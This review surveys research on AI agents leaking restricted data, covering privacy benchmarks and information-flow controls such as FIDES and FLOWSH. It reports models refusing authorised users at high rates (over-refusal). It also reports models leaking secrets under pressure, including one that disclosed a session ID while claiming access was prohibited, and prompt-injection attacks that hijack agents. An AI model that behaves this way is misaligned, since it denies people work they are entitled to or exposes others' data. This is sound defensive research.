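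With reasoning on, the secret appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer in 11% of runs. A company that stores this reasoning needs to restrict who can read it. Qiao and colleagues designed every case to contain a secret, so their percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

Newer models seem better at leaving out the secret itself, but their answers can still give it away. *InferPriv* (2026) had a second model read an assistant's reply and guess a sensitive fact about the user. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model's first guess was still right in 21.0%, 14.6% and 13.0% of cases respectively. Some guesses may have been lucky, but others could rest on real clues in the reply. For example, if an assistant booking a hotel asks about a fridge for medicine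 without being told to, the hotel learns something about the guest's health.

Someone other than the reader of the final answer may put the pieces together. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied research agents that switch between company documents and the web. Taken together, the agents' search queries often revealed company information to anyone who could see them. A company that checks only the finished report would miss this leak. Training six open models only to do the task better made the leakage worse, so the researchers developed a training method that penalises the searches that add to it.

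### Restrictions that get lost between systems

Once a company has identified the right restriction, that restriction still has to reach every system that handles the data. Wei and Xiong call it "translation loss" when this fails to happen. It is one of the problems they address in AGAC ("agentic access control"), their formal model of how agents should receive and use authority.

In one example, a company's policy is to send a summary to Alice. The agent receives a credential that allows it to send mail, and the mail server checks that the credential is valid. Every check succeeds, but none tests whether the recipient is Alice. Copilot Chat has a related gap because it doesn't recognise labels on data from external connectors.

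*EAIR* (2026) tested ten models on HR, finance and security tasks where one agent asks another for restricted data and the limits on the original request aren't passed on. According to a model that judged the answers, restricted information reached the person who made the request in 70 of 90 runs. A search for exact markers planted in the data found restricted information in only 32 runs, so a filter that looks for copied text could miss many leaks.

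The second agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to receive, but it asked questions in only six runs, and those were about business details. The result shows that models rarely make up for a missing restriction by asking about it. It doesn't show how often companies suffer such leaks, because the researchers had removed other safeguards, including access rules on individual fields.

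AGAC describes the loss mathematically. Let R be a policy, E(R) everything it permits, and τ(R) the same policy after translation for another system. Wei and Xiong assume that the translation keeps the list of permitted actions but drops any restriction the other system can't express. Dropping a restriction can only permit more:

E(R) ⊆ E(τ(R))

Suppose Alice's agent has summarised documents A and B, which only Alice and Carol may both read. The agent's own software, with policy R₁, lets it write to any of four colleagues. The mail server should apply R₂, which limits the summary to Alice and Carol. The result should be:

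E(R₁) ∩ E(R₂) = {Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice, Carol}

But the mail server understands only "may send mail". After translation, the result is:

E(R₁) ∩ E(τ(R₂)) = {Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan}

Wei and Xiong prove that no restriction is lost if every translation is "label-preserving". Such a translation keeps all labels intact, and each policy permits exactly the same things on both sides of the translation, so E(τ(R₂)) = E(R₂). The result holds for a chain of any length, provided every action also passes through the required checks.

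The proof assumes that no single translation loses a restriction, and it follows almost directly that a series of them doesn't either. The result is still useful because a company can use it to decide what to test at each connection. The company could send a labelled document from one system to the next and check whether the same people can read it afterwards.

Meeting the assumption is much harder. Wei and Xiong propose that each message carry at least four fields:

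- the data's label;
- a short code computed from the policy, so that the receiver can detect a missing restriction;
- the version of the user's grant, so that the receiver can recognise one that has been revoked;
- a sequence number, to detect repeated messages.

Neither the Model Context Protocol (MCP) nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, currently defines these fields. Even if they did, two systems would need a shared definition of each label. A supplier's server can receive the label "HR Only" intact but have no way to determine who works in its customer's HR department.

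If only one side supports labels, AGAC requires the receiver to treat unlabelled data as if it had the combined restrictions of everything it might contain. This is safe, but it could cause severe label creep. For example, an agent with access to all of a company's files might be unable to share a lunch menu that came through an older system.

Perfect translation also wouldn't protect Henry's salary. AGAC gives derived content the combined label of its sources, and under their labels Bob is already allowed to read both payroll totals.

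Wei and Xiong haven't measured AGAC in deployment. They compared 55 existing systems with the model and found none that carried one set of restrictions from the user's grant to the final action. cA2A, an extension of A2A, is the closest system they know of to label-preserving translation between organisations. Its developers checked whether authority narrowed along 5,400 generated chains of delegation, at about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over, but didn't test whether labels kept their meaning. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that one service without the necessary checks leaves a gap in enforcement, and that the whole system may have too much overhead for ordinary use.

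## Experiments on models asked to withhold what a reader may not see

When a restriction doesn't reach the system that sends a summary, the last safeguard is the language model that writes it. A company can tell the model who may know what and ask it to leave out whatever the reader may not see. In tests with invented secrets, no model both kept every secret and answered everyone entitled to an answer.

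Suppose document B says that Harlow, the company's largest customer, is leaving in June. Bob may not read B, but Carol may. A model that has read it can fail in three ways:

- It states the secret, by telling Bob that Harlow is leaving.
- It hints at the secret, for example by advising Bob not to hire anyone for the Harlow account.
- It wrongly refuses to tell Carol.

A test that searches replies for the exact secret catches only the first failure. If a test counts only leaks, a model can score well by refusing all readers, including those allowed to see the information.

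### A model with a list of authorised people

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as gatekeepers. Each prompt described a restricted item, such as a salary database, and listed the people authorised to see it. The model had to give those people the full content and refuse everyone else. Conversations lasted up to ten rounds, with another model playing the people who made the requests.

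The 216 scenarios covered four conditions, in which unauthorised people simply asked, falsely claimed authorisation, applied pressure or role-played. A reply counted as a leak if it contained a marked part of the secret or agreed to give access, so most hints were not counted. A reply to an authorised person counted as a success only if it contained the required content.

The table shows five of the newer models and two older ones with extreme results:

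| Model | Leaks to unauthorised people | Failures to serve authorised people |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (older) | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (older) | 22.7% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked, but it failed to answer two in five of the people who were entitled to an answer. Employees who are wrongly refused that often will probably look for a way round the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem of leaking too much. Reducing leaks doesn't have to mean more wrongful refusals, however, since GLM-5.3 did better on both counts than Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

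Leaks accumulated as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 had leaked to 0.3% of unauthorised people after the first round and 8.9% after the tenth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, then gave the same person a secret session ID when given a pretext, while still saying that access was prohibited. The choice of model affected leakage much more than the type of attack did.

The averages also understate how many scenarios include a leak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked to about 22% of unauthorised people, but to at least one person in 36% of the scenarios.

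Yang and colleagues then reran the test with only one person speaking to the model. GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in the group version, leaked in 32% of these conversations. It also served 99.5% of authorised people, up from 60.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less with one person than with a group. A perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a slightly different setting.

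### Adding checks around the model

In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) ran the same access test with extra software around the model. The software first records who may see the secret. A planning step then decides how to treat each person, and a separate copy of the model answers each one. Finally, ordinary code searches every reply for the secret's exact text. If a reply to an unauthorised person contains it, the code replaces that reply with a refusal.

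Each cell shows the result without the added checks, then with them:

| Model | Leaks | Failures to serve authorised people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.4% → 0% | 40.3% → 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% → 0% | 28.5% → 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% → 0% | 30.3% → 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.5% → 0% | 74.3% → 41.1% |

The zeros in the leak column follow from the design, because the final check and the scoring search for the same text. A reply that paraphrased the secret would pass both, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks could get through. Before the final check, DeepSeek V4 Pro still leaked 6.8% of the time, only slightly less often than without the added software.

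The fall in wrongful refusals is better evidence. When a separate copy of the model answers Carol, Bob's suspicious questions can't make it more cautious with her. This fits the result for GPT-5.2, which served authorised people much better when nobody else was in the conversation.

The main drawback is the extra computing. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an average scenario took 50.6 model calls instead of 6.1, and about 152,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 30,000. The waiting time fell slightly, from 148 to 131 seconds, because the copies worked in parallel.

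The leaks before the final check suggest that the copies answering unauthorised people had received the secret. Leaving it out of their prompts would have been safer and used fewer tokens.

### Group conversations without a list

Most companies don't have a list of authorised readers for every fact, so a model often has to judge what is suitable for a group, which many assistants aren't designed to do. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were organised around one person but came to involve others.

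*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested seven models on 562 invented workplace group chats. In each chat, the model spoke for one employee and had notes from that person's earlier conversations. The notes mixed private facts, such as an illness, with practical preferences, such as avoiding extra work. At the end of the chat, a colleague asked the model a question. A good answer would use the preferences without revealing the private facts.

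Another model judged the answers. It counted an answer as a leak if the answer stated or strongly implied a private fact, and as useful if the answer drew on at least one helpful detail from the notes.

With no special privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.1%. The five smaller open models leaked in 58% to 69%. This is a problem for companies that run a small model on their own computers to keep data private, because the model may still reveal the data to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it.

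The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added privacy instructions to the prompt, and the other told the model to work through the privacy question in steps:

| Defence | GPT-5.5: leaks / useful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: leaks / useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% / 82.0% | 39.1% / 74.9% |
| Strictest instructions | 9.3% / 65.8% | 9.2% / 65.8% |
| Reasoning in steps | 12.9% / 71.9% | 17.9% / 73.7% |

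The strictest instructions prevented the most leaks but also caused the largest loss of useful answers. Reasoning in steps more than halved Gemini's leaks and lowered its usefulness by only about one percentage point.

In a separate comparison, Ruzzetti and colleagues told the models which information to withhold and from whom. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of cases when the expected reader was one person, and in 26.7% when the expected readers were the whole group. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5%. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B leaked less often with a group, and the difference was slight.

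To find the cause of the leaks, the researchers asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was taking part, who already knew the private fact, and whether the group should hear it. The Llama models often gave wrong answers about who was present. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misjudged whether the group should hear the fact, or answered every question correctly and leaked it anyway. A company therefore can't rely on asking a model whether Bob should see something, because the model may not act on its own correct answer.

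*PiSAs* (2026) tests agents that serve several people at once. It labels each fact by whether it is appropriate for the task and by who may see it. The paper reports 265 scenarios, although *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a later study comparing such tests, lists 85, with four to ten users in each. *PiSAs* checks for leaks in the agents' outputs, the messages between them and their shared memory.

An agent could complete every task in *PiSAs* without a leak, but every design that reduced leaks also made the agents less useful. Dividing the data among separate agents reduced leaks a lot, largely because the agents shared less information of any kind. Memory helped agents stick to what suited the task, but it also spread more information between users. Agents were also more likely to pass on a restricted fact if it looked relevant. This is a serious problem for summaries, because a summary of the company's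 prospects may need the fact that Harlow is leaving.

Voice assistants must also work out who is speaking. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models listen to invented conversations between two or three people. In the items on selective disclosure, the assistant hears that it must keep certain facts from someone, who then asks about them. For example, a parent orders a birthday present and asks the assistant to keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks what is in the parcel.

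There were 96 of these items in English and 96 in Mandarin. The table shows how often a model met every requirement:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1 (highest reasoning setting) | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 57.3% | 19.8% |

A failed item isn't always a leak, because the assistant may instead have failed to carry out a permitted action the item required, such as ordering the present. Even so, the gap between languages suggests a company should test a model in every language its staff use.

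Some models' errors came mainly from mishearing the conversation. With a written transcript that named each speaker, Gemma 4-12B's score on the English items rose from 38.5% to 85.4%. The two Gemini models gained much less, and most of their remaining errors were in the choice of what to say.

### Personal data in medical and legal summaries

In an earlier study of summaries, *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) added invented personal details to anonymised hospital records and refugee court cases. They then asked six models, including GPT-4o, to summarise the documents without revealing those details. For comparison, two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 of the hospital records.

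The researchers measured leaks of dates, gender, location, names and race. The doctors leaked only gender, at a rate of 4%, because they used words such as "she". GPT-4o leaked gender at 8% and location at about 12%. DeepSeek-Chat leaked location less often than GPT-4o but gender more often, at 16%.

Writing the summary first and removing personal details in a second step worked well. Adding sample summaries to the prompt improved quality but increased leaks from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat. These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The study also showed a weakness in automated scoring, since neither GPT-4o nor a standard detection tool recognised pronouns as revealing gender.

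One DeepSeek-Chat summary contained a more surprising mistake. Under the heading "Removed PII" (personally identifiable information), it listed the person's name and age.

### Finished documents that reveal what was removed

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang studied this kind of mistake in detail in *Nothing to See Here* (September 2026). They call a statement about an edit a "revision trace" if it appears in the text that reaches the reader.

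Suppose Alice asks her agent for a summary of documents A and B. She then remembers that Bob will read it and asks the agent to take out the part about Harlow. The agent does so, but begins its reply with "I've removed the section on Harlow leaving in June." If Alice forwards the whole reply, Bob learns from that sentence that Harlow is leaving in June.

The researchers first searched public collections of chatbot conversations and found 26,753 requests to revise something. Of the revised replies, 8.8% contained a trace. The rate was much higher when a user withdrew something, at 36.8% in the largest collection.

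The researchers then built 100 tasks, such as writing research briefs, messages and reports on data, in which users asked for an item to be included and later withdrew it. In one version of the test, the model had all the material in the conversation, while in the other it worked as an agent and searched files. The results combine data from six models, two each from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), DeepSeek (V4 Flash and V4 Pro) and Zhipu AI (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3).

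About half of the finished replies mentioned the edit (56.9% in conversation and 50.3% for agents). Some of these mentions named the item, some only described it, as in "I removed the medical detail," and others indicated only that something had changed. To measure the harm, the researchers gave the reply alone to another model, which identified the withdrawn item in 13.7% of conversation replies and 13.4% of agent replies.

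The traces caused most of the disclosures. When the researchers deleted the sentence containing the trace, the number of replies that revealed the item fell from 303 to 24. When they instead deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length, the number fell only to 293.

The reading model identified 18.7% of withdrawn personal information but none of the passwords and similar credentials. Models may withhold text that looks like a password more reliably than a sentence about a customer.

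Most traces were in the remarks before or after the document, where Alice could easily delete them. Automated checks found traces inside the document itself in 4.6% of conversation replies and 13.8% of agent replies. Human reviewers confirmed traces in only 3.6% and 7.6% of these replies, respectively, so the automated rate for agents was nearly twice the confirmed rate.

Mentioning the item only when it has to be excluded is safer. The reading model could identify the item in 5.9% of replies when the user first named it in the final message, to rule it out, and in 14.7% when the user had asked for it earlier and then withdrew the request.

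The researchers compared several defences. In the table, a successful reply is one that reaches the reader with the required content and doesn't let the reading model identify the withdrawn item. Each cell gives the result for conversations, then for agents:

| Defence | Withdrawn item identified | Successful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% / 13.4% | 74.5% / 74.5% |
| Privacy instructions based on the recipient | 2.7% / 10.1% | 79.3% / 77.2% |
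| Sending only the body of the document | 0.6% / 2.9% | 83.2% / 80.1% |
| Filtering out sentences with traces | 1.3% / 3.1% | 84.8% / 81.3% |

The filter produced the most successful replies, but it used the test's own record of what the user had withdrawn and what had to stay. A real product would need to infer this from the conversation. Sending only the body is simpler and did almost as well. A stricter version that required the model to put the document in a separate field almost eliminated leaks in conversations, but 17.8% of requests produced no valid document, mostly because DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't follow the format.

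Telling four of the models to return the document without any notes reduced traces from 59.7% to 27.5%. This is worth doing because it takes no real effort, but Alice should still read the reply before she sends it. Starting a new conversation without document B would be even safer, because the model would have nothing to remove.

### How far to trust the numbers

As in the tests by Qiao and colleagues, the researchers invented most of these situations to contain a secret, so the leak rates don't show how often leaks happen in ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing models and defences on the same test. Real work could be harder in some ways, because documents rarely say clearly which facts are restricted, and a conversation may last for weeks.

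Automated judges add some uncertainty, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little. In *MSI-Bench*, the judge agreed with people on 82.6% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with each other (79.3%). Exact text searches are more repeatable but miss hints, like those that may have helped a second model guess private facts in *InferPriv*.

A model that leaks nothing in a test may still leak in use. GPT-5.2 leaked in none of its 216 group scenarios. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of a leak, the chance of no leaks in 216 is (1 − *p*)²¹⁶, which is 5% when *p* is about 1.4%. The result therefore can't rule out a leak rate that high with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company with 10,000 similar conversations a year would have about 140 leaks.

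That calculation also assumes that the company's conversations resemble the test. GPT-5.2's rate of 32% when it spoke to one person shows how wrong this assumption can be. A model's discretion is therefore useful as a second safeguard, particularly against mistakes in access lists. If a secret must not reach Bob, the company should keep document B out of the model's prompt or use a control outside the model to determine where the text can go.

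## FIDES: tracking restrictions through an agent's work

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, controls where an agent can send data and does not rely on the model to make that decision. It uses information-flow control, which labels every piece of data, combines the labels when data is combined, and checks the resulting label before the agent sends any data out.

### How labels combine

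Costa and colleagues require the labels to form a lattice, which for their purposes is a set with an order (⊑) and a join (⊔). L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that L₂ is at least as strict as L₁. The join of two labels is the loosest label that is at least as strict as both.

With reader sets, a smaller set is stricter:

S₁ ⊑ S₂ exactly when S₂ ⊆ S₁

A label at least as strict as both S₁ and S₂ must therefore be a subset of both. The loosest one is the largest such subset, which is their intersection:

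S₁ ⊔ S₂ = S₁ ∩ S₂

This is the reader-set rule again, so combining documents A and B gives the reader set {Alice, Carol}. The result is the same whichever document the agent opens first and however often it opens each one, which is convenient because nobody can predict the order in which an agent will work.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. Anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted. Each piece of data has both kinds of label, and FIDES joins each kind separately.

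### Alice's two documents

An agent works in a loop. Its software sends the conversation so far to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. FIDES labels each result and keeps a label for the whole conversation, which is the join of the labels on everything in it.

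| Step | Who may read the conversation |
|---|---|
| Alice asks for a summary of A and B | Everyone |
| The agent opens A | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| The agent opens B | Alice, Carol |
| The model writes the summary | Alice, Carol |
| The model asks to send it to Bob | Alice, Carol: FIDES refuses |
| The model asks to send it to Carol | Alice, Carol: FIDES sends it |

The first row follows the default in FIDES, which treats the user's own request as public. A company could give it a stricter label.

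The model doesn't control the last two steps. FIDES compares the recipients with the label regardless of the wording, so it treats a paraphrase of document B the same as a copied sentence.

The standard version checks tool calls but not the agent's replies to its user. This is fine in a private chat, but in a shared channel the reply reaches Bob, so the company would have to check replies too. Costa and colleagues note that moving the check earlier in the loop would cover them.

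### Choosing which checks to apply

FIDES has two basic checks. The reader check allows a message only if every recipient is in the reader set. The trust check allows an action only if untrusted data did not influence it, which is meant to stop hidden instructions from steering the agent.

A company can require one check, either or both. The choice matters a great deal for Alice's summary. The table assumes that the model has read both documents in full:

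| Rule for sending | To Bob, both documents trusted | To Bob, one untrusted | To Carol, both trusted | To Carol, one untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust check only | Sent | Refused | Sent | Refused |
| Reader check only | Refused | Refused | Sent | Sent |
| Either check | Sent | Refused | Sent | Sent |
| Both checks | Refused | Refused | Sent | Refused |

Under the "either" rule, Bob gets the summary as long as both documents come from trusted colleagues. The reasoning is that if no outsider could have influenced the agent, Alice must have intended to send it. Researchers call this robust declassification. It is a reasonable defence against attackers, but it doesn't prevent Alice's original mistake, because she did intend to send the summary, even though she had no right to share what was in B.

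A company that wants to enforce its access lists therefore has to require the reader check. This is easy to overlook because both successors to FIDES described below use the "either" rule for outgoing data in their tests.

### Hiding documents in variables

Once the agent has opened A and B, the reader check also stops it from telling Bob that a meeting has moved. FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted documents out of the conversation. If a tool result has a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as "document_B", so the conversation's label doesn't change.

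The model can still use the variable in a tool call. FIDES then replaces the name with the stored text and checks that text's own label. The agent can send Bob a message about the meeting, but it can't send him the contents of "document_B".

To summarise documents it can't see, the main model asks a second model to do it:

1. The main model names the two variables and writes an instruction, such as "Summarise these in one page."
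2. The second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and writes the summary.
3. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the label {Alice, Carol}.
4. The main model asks to send that variable to Carol, and FIDES allows it.

The main model has now organised the job without reading either document. If document B contains a hidden instruction to email its contents to an outsider, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send email, though the instruction could still distort the summary.

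This approach works when the next step doesn't depend on the documents' contents. Suppose Alice instead asks her agent to book a meeting with the sales team if document B shows that a customer is leaving. The main model needs this information to choose the next step. It can open the variable, which makes the conversation as restricted as B, or it can have the second model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

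FIDES records the answer's format in its label because a yes-or-no answer can hold much less information than free text. It carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight options carries at most three. A company can write a rule that lets the agent act on these short answers even when the source is restricted or untrusted.

Keeping answers short is a sensible defense against hidden instructions, because it is hard to fit an attack into a one-word answer. It protects secrets less well, because a single yes or no can reveal one. If the secret is that Harlow is leaving, the answer to "Is Harlow leaving?" gives it away. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so a company would need to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

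### What the guarantee leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their basic system can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps that the agent might carry out, and imagine running exactly those steps on two sets of company data that differ only in their secrets. The steps must have the same public effects both times. More formally, if *g* is the combined effect of the steps and =ₚ means "has the same public part", then:

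if d₁ =ₚ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)

This rules out copying a secret into a public message, but it doesn't cover the agent's choice of steps, which may also depend on the secret. Suppose Bob usually gets an invitation to the monthly Harlow meeting, but this month the agent reads document B and doesn't send one. No text from B has reached Bob, but he may guess why he wasn't invited.

A stronger property, non-interference, would cover such choices. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially ban every action with a publicly visible effect once the agent had used a tool that might read secret data. That would stop most office work. Their compromise seems right for ordinary company documents, though an organisation with a few very sensitive secrets might prefer to keep agents away from them.

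The proof also doesn't cover clues from timing or the size of network messages. The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. In their tests, the researchers assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, though they acknowledged that someone might have shared it more widely. Even correct labels wouldn't protect Henry's salary, because Bob's agent could work it out from totals that Bob is allowed to read.

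### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack, along with 36 attacks. They compared it with a basic planner, the part of an agent that manages the loop, which had no variables. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
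|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, an early reasoning model that was better at using the variables. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where most tools were allowed to work with untrusted data, so the variables only made the job harder. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner. The researchers counted no successful attacks against any planner with the checks on.

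These results are now historical, since both models are long out of date. They are also weak evidence about reader sets, because AgentDojo mainly tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and the researchers hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The researchers also didn't use the fixed answer formats. The results show that strict checks can stop such attacks and that variables recover some of the lost work, but they don't measure how often an office would run into the reader check.

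### Planning around the checks

FIDES doesn't give the model the rules it must follow, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a successor, Prudentia, that gives the model information about the labels and checks. Before the model opens a variable, it must explain why and list its next planned steps.

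Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If a colleague's email lists ten tasks, Alice can approve the email once instead of approving each action separately.

The researchers measured how often a person had to step in, assuming the person would approve every legitimate request. On AgentDojo with the o4-mini model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

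Halving the number of approval requests is worth a small loss in completed tasks, because people stop reading requests that appear too often. The improvement again concerns untrusted data. The researchers deliberately gave Prudentia no equivalent way for Alice to release confidential data in advance.

### Following data through a command shell

FIDES works best with tools that do one predictable thing, such as sending an email. Many agents also use a command shell. One shell command can start several programs, open hundreds of files and contact a server, and nobody can reliably tell from its text what it will do.

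FLOWSH, a shell designed by Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, watches what the command does instead. It runs each command in a closed environment, records every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and joins their labels:

label of a command's output = label of the conversation ⊔ labels of its inputs

Files, server responses and variables passed to the command all count as inputs. FLOWSH holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, so a person can still reject them. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received.

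FLOWSH also stores each file's label with the file. If Alice's agent saves its summary on Monday and opens it in a new conversation on Thursday, the label is still {Alice, Carol}. This prevents a common way of losing restrictions, at least on one computer. The Linux file system keeps the label in its records, so the label wouldn't normally survive if Alice emailed the file.

The researchers tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a standard test of command-line work. They compared it with several alternatives, including a "lax" environment that allows everything and, when a person is available, asks for approval of any action it can't guarantee to be safe:

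| Measure | Lax environment | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Own tasks completed, nobody to approve | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, nobody to approve | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

The attack test was severe. Once the model had read the malicious text, the attacker could dictate everything it wrote.

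Nearly all the difficulty came from tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data. Without a person to approve actions, the agent completed only 6 of 27 such runs, but all 24 of the others. Fifteen of those 24 used confidential data from trusted sources. They succeeded partly because of the "either" rule, which lets an agent send confidential data anywhere if no untrusted data has influenced it. Kim and colleagues point out that a company can remove that exception. They expect this to mean more approvals or fewer completed tasks, but didn't measure either effect.

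With FLOWSH, each command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than a tenth of a second in the lax environment, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. The labels are often too strict, which is a bigger practical problem than this modest slowdown. FLOWSH counts a file as an input even if a program opens it without reading it. It also restricts files that a command wrote before opening anything confidential, because it doesn't track the order in which files are opened and written.

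### Label creep between agents

Label creep happens because the join can only make a label stricter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other organisations, calls this "label explosion" and warns that a label covering everything is useless.

The problem can spread when several agents work together. Suppose a finance agent sends salary data to a report-writing agent through a coordinator. The coordinator doesn't need the salaries, but they are now in its conversation, so it can no longer send Bob a lunch invitation. A direct link between the other two agents would avoid this.

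*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) used a simulation to test how much a better arrangement of agents could help. Each simulated task was a series of tool calls, some of which needed results from others. Certain calls introduced a "high" label, which spread to every agent that received or passed on the data, and agents never lost the label. The paper measured harm as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it.

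The main comparison used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each and ten networks of five working agents. These included a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, a hierarchy, a mesh in which every agent could contact every other, and an ideal network with exactly the links each task needed. The researchers simulated ten million runs for each network.

Networks with more direct links had less harm. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), was −0.96 between harm and density, the share of possible links that exist. It was 0.87 between harm and the average number of steps between agents. With four sensitive calls in a task, the mesh did as well as the ideal network, while the ring had about three percentage points more harm, the hierarchy about four and the star about five.

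Using more agents also helped, because each one has a separate conversation that can stay unrestricted. But it gives the company more links to monitor. A mesh of *n* agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking, was less burdensome and reduced harm in every network.

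Even the ideal network couldn't prevent label creep, because some calls really did depend on sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need both good design and a way to lift restrictions.

The simulation supports that conclusion, but the exact numbers need some caution. The correlations come from only nine networks, since the ideal one changes with each task. The simulation used no language model, and it may overstate harm because it counted every call that ran under the high label, even if no rule would have blocked it. But label creep could be worse in a real company, because the simulation had only two labels. Two agents with the high label could exchange data without making anything stricter. With reader sets, an agent with {Alice, Bob} and another with {Alice, Carol} would both end up with {Alice} if they shared everything.

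More precise tracking could remove some unnecessary restrictions. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that works out which inputs mattered to an answer, then has the model write the answer again from only those. If document B made no difference, the new answer needs only A's label, and Bob can see it. This is safer than asking the model whether it used B, because the model that writes the final version hasn't seen B.

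### Who may release a summary

Precise tracking doesn't help if Bob needs a fact that comes only from document B. Somebody then has to declassify it.

In Prudentia, the agent asks its user to approve each message that fails the checks. Kolluri and colleagues rejected a general "declassify" button because whether releasing private data is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Their caution makes sense, because if Alice declassified B as a whole, her agent could send it to anyone for the rest of the task. Approving a single message lets the agent send only that text, and only to one person.

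However, Alice has no authority to release document B, so the request should go to the owner of each source that the recipient can't read:

- For Bob, this is the owner of B, because he may already read A.
- For Dan, it is the owner of A.
- For Erin, who may read neither, it is both owners.

This rule reduces the number of requests. If a summary draws on ten documents and Bob may read nine of them, the agent needs to ask only one owner. After the owner of B agrees, the summary's label becomes {Alice, Bob, Carol}. Bob can read it, but his agent still can't forward it to Dan.

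Owners would need to see the exact text and the recipient's name, and many would soon tire of checking them. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Some owners might instead refuse every request, much as officials over-classify. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a record of the data's sources would help people decide better.

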